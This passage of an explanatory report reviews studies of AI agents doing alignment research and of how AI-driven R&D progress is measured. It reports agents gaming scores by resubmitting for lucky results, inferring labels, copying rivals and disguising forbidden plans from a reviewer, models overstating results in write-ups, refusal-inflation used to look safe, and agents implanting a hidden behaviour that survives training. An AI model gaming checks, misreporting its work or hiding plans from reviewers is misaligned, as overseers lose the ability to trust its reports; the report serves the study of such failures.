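This makes sense because each method needs few submissions. An agent can confirm a shortcut in the data with one or two scores. Inferring a label takes a few, and the agents concentrated on the five examples they were least sure about. Picking lucky seeds takes one submission per seed, but selection bias shrinks slowly as the number of tries falls, and ten tries give nearly half as much inflation as 1,000.

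A limit strict enough to work also removes most of the guidance that scores provide. With ten submissions in 500 hours, agents would get one score for every 50 hours of work. Wen and colleagues mention the finding only briefly and give no rates of gaming at different limits, so it is better evidence that moderate limits fail than that ten is the right number. They limited only how often the agents got a score. One-bit feedback would restrict how much each score reveals, making labels much harder to infer, but an agent could still use it to confirm that a shortcut works.

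### Transfer to other data and models

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods discovered on the chat task to mathematics and programming. They could adjust settings but not the methods themselves. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming because it relied on the student's first guesses, which were much worse for programs.

Wen and colleagues also tried a leading method, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they failed to get good enough guesses from the larger model, and had tried only one simple way of doing so. Still, the study's most practical test found no clear benefit, and the mixed results suggest that some methods depended on features of the models and data used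 in the search.

### Ten alignment failures

In the second project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, using public benchmarks as the score. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

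The set-up closed some of the earlier loopholes. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could no longer change one answer at a time and watch the score. They never saw the benchmark questions. Before each training run, agents had to describe their method in writing, and a language model checked the code against the description and the rules. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's answers.

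For each benchmark, the measure of success was

safety headroom closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score),

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half its headroom. The formula resembles PGR, but the top of the scale is perfection instead of what a well-taught model achieves.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the search score was the geometric mean of the fraction of headroom closed on each. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it makes no progress on one of them, the score is zero. This stops an agent from scoring well by mastering one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

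In an extra experiment, one team of agents saw only one benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but 2.0% on a second one and −11.9% on a third. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with three benchmarks for jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals, and the gains again hardly carried over.

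### Comparison with researchers' ideas

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures, then implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. The first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, includes the individual scores:

| Failure | Best agent method (%) | Best human idea (%) | Number of human ideas |
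|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96 | 0 | 5 |
| Deception | 82 | 68 | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 79 | 15 | 3 |
| Jailbreaks | 67 | 10 | 7 |
| Social bias | 60 | 0 | 4 |
| Power seeking | 41 | 23 | 1 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's beliefs) | 26 | 12 | 4 |

All figures show the amount of headroom closed. The comparison favors the humans, because their column includes ideas that failed a check on the model's general abilities, while the agents' methods had to pass it.

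The agents won every time, but the conditions favored them. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test it, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. The geometric mean also puts first attempts at a disadvantage, since an idea that helps on two benchmarks and slightly hurts a third scores zero. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and say that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

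The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass the best human idea, and 14.5 hours for jailbreaks. Until then, a person's untested idea was better than anything five agents had found by experiment. But an agent costs about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150, so a slower start matters little if the search score can be trusted.

Chance probably accounts for a small part of the lead. The benchmarks have about 200 examples on average, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points. If the original score was 50%, chance could add 6 or 7 points on one benchmark, and less when several are combined. The gaps for prompt injection and jailbreaks are far too large to be chance, but chance could explain some of the 14-point lead on sycophancy.

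### Checks outside the training metric

Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark for each of the ten failures and never mentioned it to the agents. The method with the highest search score beat the untrained model on all ten. The researchers then used these results to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so the held-out benchmark became a selection score for the methods they chose.

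Two further checks played no part in that choice. One was to train a larger model with the same method. The gain on deception held in a model with 4.5 times as many parameters, and results were similar for the other failures in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The other check was an audit with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a situation, talks to the model under test, and tries to provoke the bad behaviour. A judge then rates the worst moment of the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

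For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the ranking:

| Rank by search score | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Above that point, the search score kept rising, but the audit score improved by 0.4 for prompt injection and not at all for deception. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to tell whether the gains stopped or only slowed.

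The headroom formula can also be applied to the audit. The winning method for prompt injection closed 79% of the headroom on the benchmarks and about 86% on the audit. The winning method for deception closed 82% on the benchmarks and about 28% on the audit. The scales differ, and the audit is a severe test because it counts the worst moment of a conversation. Even so, someone who saw only the benchmark result would think the deception problem was much closer to solved than someone who saw only the audit result.

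The training also lowered scores on a test of following instructions, such as keeping to a given format, and the official check missed this. Scores fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check passed these methods because, with 200 questions, it could detect only drops of roughly 11 to 13 points or more. The first version of the paper described general capability as preserved, and the later version described it as "largely" preserved.

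### When the audit becomes the score

In a further experiment, twelve agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve spent a week training one with 72 billion. Here the search score was the Petri audit, which covered ten kinds of harm at once. The easiest way to look safer was to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues had expected this and rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original.

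On the smaller model, the best method that passed scored 21.6, while the best rejected one scored 48.0. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. The winning model was exactly at the rule's limit, as expected when a search keeps the highest score a rule permits, so the result depends heavily on where the researchers set that limit. They could set one because they had anticipated this side effect, but the score would not have revealed a side effect that nobody was measuring.

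Anthropic also tried the approach on its own models. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and closed 65% of the safety gap on the audit. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples, but it picked the best of more than 50 attempts using the same audit, so the 65% probably overstates the improvement.

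### How independent the checks are

In the main experiments, the agents could not change the held-back benchmarks or the audit, and they got no feedback from either. But a check that an agent does not control can still make the same mistakes as the agent.

Anthropic's models did most of the work at every stage. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods and reviewed the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the audit conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the agents' records for cheating, and Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases it found. If these models share a blind spot, such as mistaking evasive answers for honest ones, an agent could produce evasive models and the judge could approve them without either breaking a rule.

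Bowkis and colleagues argue that large bodies of AI-generated evidence deserve distrust partly because models with similar training may make correlated errors. If two checks each miss one faulty method in ten and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if they miss the same methods, the second check catches nothing that the first missed, and one in ten still gets through.

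The overlap is partial. Most of the benchmarks came from outside groups, although Chen and colleagues chose and adapted them, and some are scored by fixed rules instead of a model. The small models came from other developers. Anthropic has released the code and benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat the work. An easy next step would be to have another developer's model and some people regrade the same audit conversations. If they agreed with Claude's grades, a blind spot specific to Claude would be much less likely.

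The figures on cheating need the same caution, because Claude models detected these cases in the work of another Claude model and the true number could be higher. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), none of which became a reported method. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a luckier score, in ten it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category.

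### A rising score that hid problems

A team at Arcadia Impact, an alignment research organisation, looked more closely at what agents do during a run. Its 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, describes three of the team's projects. In each, four to six Claude agents worked, usually for about 16 hours, and submitted up to about 200 results. A program scored every submission on held-out data and posted the score to a shared leaderboard.

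The team's main tool was the check-in, in which they copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without a competition. Another model then rated how well the agent's answers and actions matched what the researchers wanted.

In the first project, the agents had to teach a model sets of linked concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing ones. The score rose steadily, and a researcher who knew the task well thought the run had gone smoothly, but the check-ins revealed problems the researcher had missed. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the public score and was trying to raise the held-out score directly. A third had submitted more than ten near-copies of one method in a row, because the leaderboard kept each agent's best score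 and the scores were noisy. The team says this did not spoil the overall result.

In the third project, agents had to gather evidence for an essay arguing that Claude was shaping the opinions of AI safety researchers, and language models graded the drafts. The grades were so noisy that the same text could get 5.75 one time and 3.0 the next. After about 150 submissions the essay had hardly changed, because the agents were resubmitting it for a better grade. Comments from the researchers, new scoring weights and a draft written by a person did not stop this for long. The agents kept following their original instruction, to maximise the score, over later ones. A second run with a different Claude model had the same problem. The team notes that it had told the agents what to conclude, which may have made the gaming more likely by suggesting that misrepresenting results was acceptable.

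A quick look at a run can also make it seem worse than it was. The researcher dismissed the whole second essay run, but check-ins showed that after a restart, one agent had stopped resubmitting and started collecting real data. It went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place.

The second project had the best outcome. The agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. Their methods reached the maximum official score almost immediately, so they built harder tests and used those to find a method that worked. When the team repeated the run, the new agents did much the same. The team concludes that its best runs are those in which agents don't concentrate on raising a score. Two runs of one task are weak evidence for that, especially since this task also had a clear goal that agents could test in new ways.

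These are three chosen examples, with no count of how often each problem occurs. They do show that a leaderboard is a poor record of how a run went, much as readers could learn little from finished AI-written papers without the logs and code. But the full record is hard to read, because the agents' descriptions of their work grew so full of private jargon that researchers struggled to follow them. Chen and colleagues required a written plan before each training run, which may help, but nobody has tested how much.

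Check-ins take little effort, but an agent can answer falsely, and asking about competition may prompt the answer. The team wants to test several other remedies: restarting agents with new goals when they drift, using reviewers whose errors are less correlated, and having models debate or summarise the work. It also plans to give some agents a secret objective and see whether its oversight catches them.

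In all three teams' work, agents resubmitted in the hope of a lucky score, using repeated seeds, unchanged models or identical essays. Each time, the rules rewarded the highest score an agent had ever received. A simple fix would be to score the finalists again on fresh data or average several new grades, which would remove most of the reward for luck.

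## How AI developers and outside groups measure AI-driven research

Developers also publish figures about their research as a whole, such as how much of it AI now does and how much faster their models are improving. Outsiders may rely on these figures, because several proposals for slowing AI development depend on knowing its speed. But the developer usually holds the data, does the scoring and decides what to release.

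### What developers report about themselves

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models. As with other language-model graders, these models may share Claude's blind spots, and a newer model may rate the same work higher than an older one would.

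Claude's 26% share of the work is also different from the speed-up it produces. If Claude finished that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

Another internal test compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Claude's result as 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article describes the test both as picking a better step than the human and as matching the human's judgement. These are different measures, because a model that always copied the researcher would score 100% on matching without ever picking a better step. The result also depends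 on which moments were chosen, since a better step would be easier to find if the researcher had gone wrong at most of them.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. This shows that a large share of AI-written code need not come with faster progress. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because the companies measure different things with different tests.

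A company can also choose how to word a result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, the evaluation group, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was literally consistent with that number, but "about two" would have been more informative.

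### Perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a simpler measure. Developers train a language model in two main stages. The model learns to predict text in pretraining, then practises tasks and gets rewards for good results in reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining.

Suppose the next two tokens of a text are ones to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its average loss is

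(ln 2 + ln 8) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.39,

and its perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two always rank models in the same order.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code that the company keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

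Pachocki's argument starts from the fact that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it. A program can store a token in fewer bits if a model gave it a high probability, so when loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the same code takes up about 23% less space. Pachocki thinks most new abilities come from better compression. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

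Next-token prediction loss has several advantages as a measure. The correct answer is the token that comes next in the text, so there is no grader whose standards could drift. Loss also changes smoothly, and Patel (2026) notes that it scales predictably with computing power, which makes it easy to forecast, whereas direct tests of ability are expensive. It also reflects improvements in training efficiency, which a limit on computing power alone would not account for.

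Pachocki also wants a measure that works regardless of how much of the research AI does. But a fall in loss looks the same whether people, agents or more hardware caused it, so the measure can show that pretraining is speeding up but not that AI is the reason.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, re-analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They fitted two straight lines to the 13 models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

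The sevenfold figure is quite uncertain. Other ways of fitting the trend give a fourfold to tenfold acceleration, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The figure also depends heavily on how slowly loss was falling in the earlier period. If loss had been falling by 0.05 a year before 2026, the same recent rate would be only a threefold acceleration.

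In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gives a plausible reason for the slow start: OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, in a model from around March 2026. On this account, much of the acceleration is catch-up that ordinary human research could explain.

This account fits Mowshowitz's (2026) observation, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. It also fits Anthropic's loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was flat, and that Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 is less clear. AI may still have contributed, but the change in slope is weak evidence that it did.

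The change in slope could also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that newer models train more on code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general improvement.

Broader measures of ability don't show the same break. Techkoll cites the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, and METR's own index. Both combine the results of many tests into one score. METR hypothesizes that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens to work through a problem before answering. Under this hypothesis, better use of those tokens could raise test results while loss hardly changed. Faster progress in loss might then replace that source of gains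 without a visible break in the indexes.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that it misses what happens after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's examples, with scores from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

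| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan uses one company's private measure, AECI, to criticise another's. The profile *Epoch AI* on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's website says that AECI relies mostly on internal benchmarks and that its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. But Kaplan's objection doesn't depend on AECI, because reinforcement learning also produced large gains on the public index.

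Loss can also fail to reward accuracy, even on the text where it is measured. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that choosing the model with the lower perplexity doesn't always select the more accurate one. A model that becomes more confident also has to become accurate enough to justify it. Take two models that answer yes/no questions:

| | Correct answers | Probability given to its own answer | Loss | Perplexity |
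|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| New model | 90% | 99.9% | 0.69 | 2.00 |

The new model makes half as many mistakes, but each one costs it far more because it was almost certain.

The second drawback is that a developer can change its loss through the details of training or the format of the test. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, gives an example that involves no bad faith. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If a model's total loss on a line of code is 12, its loss per token is 1.0 when the line is split into 12 tokens and 0.75 when it is split into 16. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead, as autoresearch does with val_bpb, would fix this.

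Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. Gaming in a research loop lowers the reported loss, but a developer approaching a limit would want to raise it. The developer could train its model to give 10% of the probability at every step to a token that never appears in the test, and have its software ignore that token when customers use the model. This would raise the loss by −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, for example from 0.68 to about 0.79, without making the model less capable. An inspector with the model's weights could catch this quite easily, but someone who received only the reported loss could not.

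Davidmanheim still thinks that perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, provided the developer isn't deliberately sabotaging its own score. That is a fair argument for using perplexity to track progress, but a much weaker one for using it to set a limit that would cost a company money to follow.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss alone would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

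### How much would a limit on loss miss?

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* quantifies the first objection. It predicts the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and its loss before reinforcement learning. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in loss.

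Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the rate of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which he considers far from certain. Companies would also put more effort into everything the limit didn't cover, and past data can't show how much progress that would add.

The study answers part of Ord's criticism. Ivanov measured loss separately on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and the type of text made little difference to the result. So OpenAI's use of code may not matter much, although this result doesn't address the small size of its test set.

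### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has also studied one developer from the inside, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

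They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a speed-up of near 1.3 or 3 times. Their main measurement was the trend in AECI, which had become 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When they included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

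METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that growth in the computing power used for training did not speed up over the period, which rules out faster growth in computing power as an alternative explanation.

Another objection is harder to dismiss. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's progress on the public ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI research assistants had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Anthropic may instead have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year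 later than OpenAI.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some support to the first half of this argument. Three of the four measures it examined had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. METR saw internal evidence that might settle how much they contributed, but readers can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

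Anthropic described the removed material as information that could help its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. This is much better than a silent edit, because readers know where the gaps are. But they still have to trust METR's judgement about the missing evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

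Outside access still changed the account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Tests of what agents can do alone

Company-wide figures mix the agents' work with people's work. Two outside groups instead gave agents a research problem and checked the results.

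Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which Epoch could tell because it had the human result for comparison.

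Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method. This kind of test stops measuring rediscovery once the answer is in a model's training data. It also covers only one problem, and a model that fails to rediscover one particular advance might find a different one.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues used two research questions whose answers were unpublished, so that the agents would not already know them. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the results and rejected both.

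The original researchers knew the questions well and could notice faults that no score would reveal. But two rejections are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the researchers may have judged rival answers to their own questions too harshly. Mixing in papers by other human researchers, with the names removed, would show whether they had.

These failures are compatible with METR's estimate that progress has doubled. An agent that can do all the engineering saves a researcher a lot of time, even if the researcher still has to decide what to try and whether the result means anything. Anthropic's alignment agents had beaten human researchers on problems with a precise score, which open-ended research lacks.

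### Tasks that take days

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks.

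The original tasks can't measure horizons that long. Most of them took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once models solve nearly all of them, the scores barely distinguish one model from another. If one model solves 95 of 100 tasks and another solves 97, the 2-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.8 points, and the two models could have very different horizons. On many tasks, models now match or beat the skilled people METR has tested, so the human results are no longer much of a target.

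The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some early doublings look more impressive than they were, and a steady doubling time doesn't guarantee steady progress in ability.

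Longer tasks are also expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. If the tasks had to lengthen as fast as the models' horizons, the same number of human attempts would take about ten times as many hours a year later.

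Epoch AI builds its index partly from results that developers publish, which may be biased because developers can leave out tests on which their models did badly. It therefore also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report results whether they are good or bad. This limits selective reporting, but Epoch acknowledges that developers can still train models to do well on well-known benchmarks.

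### The parts of independence

"Independent" can refer to who holds the data, who does the scoring, who pays, or who may publish. Few of these measurements are independent in every respect:

| Measurement | Holds the data | Does the scoring | Pays | May publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's record of its loss | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| METR's re-analysis of that record | OpenAI | OpenAI scores the models, METR fits the trend | METR | METR |
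| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic runs most tests, METR analyses them | METR, with free tokens from Anthropic | METR, after Anthropic's cuts |

METR was free to criticise OpenAI's figures but could not check whether they were right. At Anthropic, it had access to far more information but was less free to publish. For a research loop, control over the data and the scoring code matters most, because an agent can exploit either. When a company is being measured, the right to publish matters just as much, because an accurate score doesn't help outsiders if the company can withhold it.

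FrontierMath shows how a company that funds a benchmark can also gain access to its problems. Epoch AI launched the benchmark, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier model. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, with solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that it was holding back a further set that OpenAI could not see. It also admitted that it should have been more open with the contributors.

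When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. This doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the gap came from each difference. A score from a run that Epoch controlled, on problems that OpenAI had never held, would have been much less open to dispute.

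A test is hard to keep private even when the tester owns it. To score a closed model, the tester normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them unless it has agreed not to keep them. Each use also reveals a little more of the test, so the tester needs a supply of new questions and, for long tasks, must also pay for new human attempts.

Perplexity has an advantage because any new text can serve as a test without anyone writing an answer. Ivanov got fresh data by collecting text from after the models' training ended, but he could calculate the loss himself only because the models' weights were public. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so their figures can't be compared directly, and an outsider would need their cooperation to run both companies' models on the same text. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan's proposals include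 placing outside evaluators inside the companies. If those evaluators brought their own text, they could replace it regularly and rescore the older models each time, so that an easier sample wouldn't look like progress.
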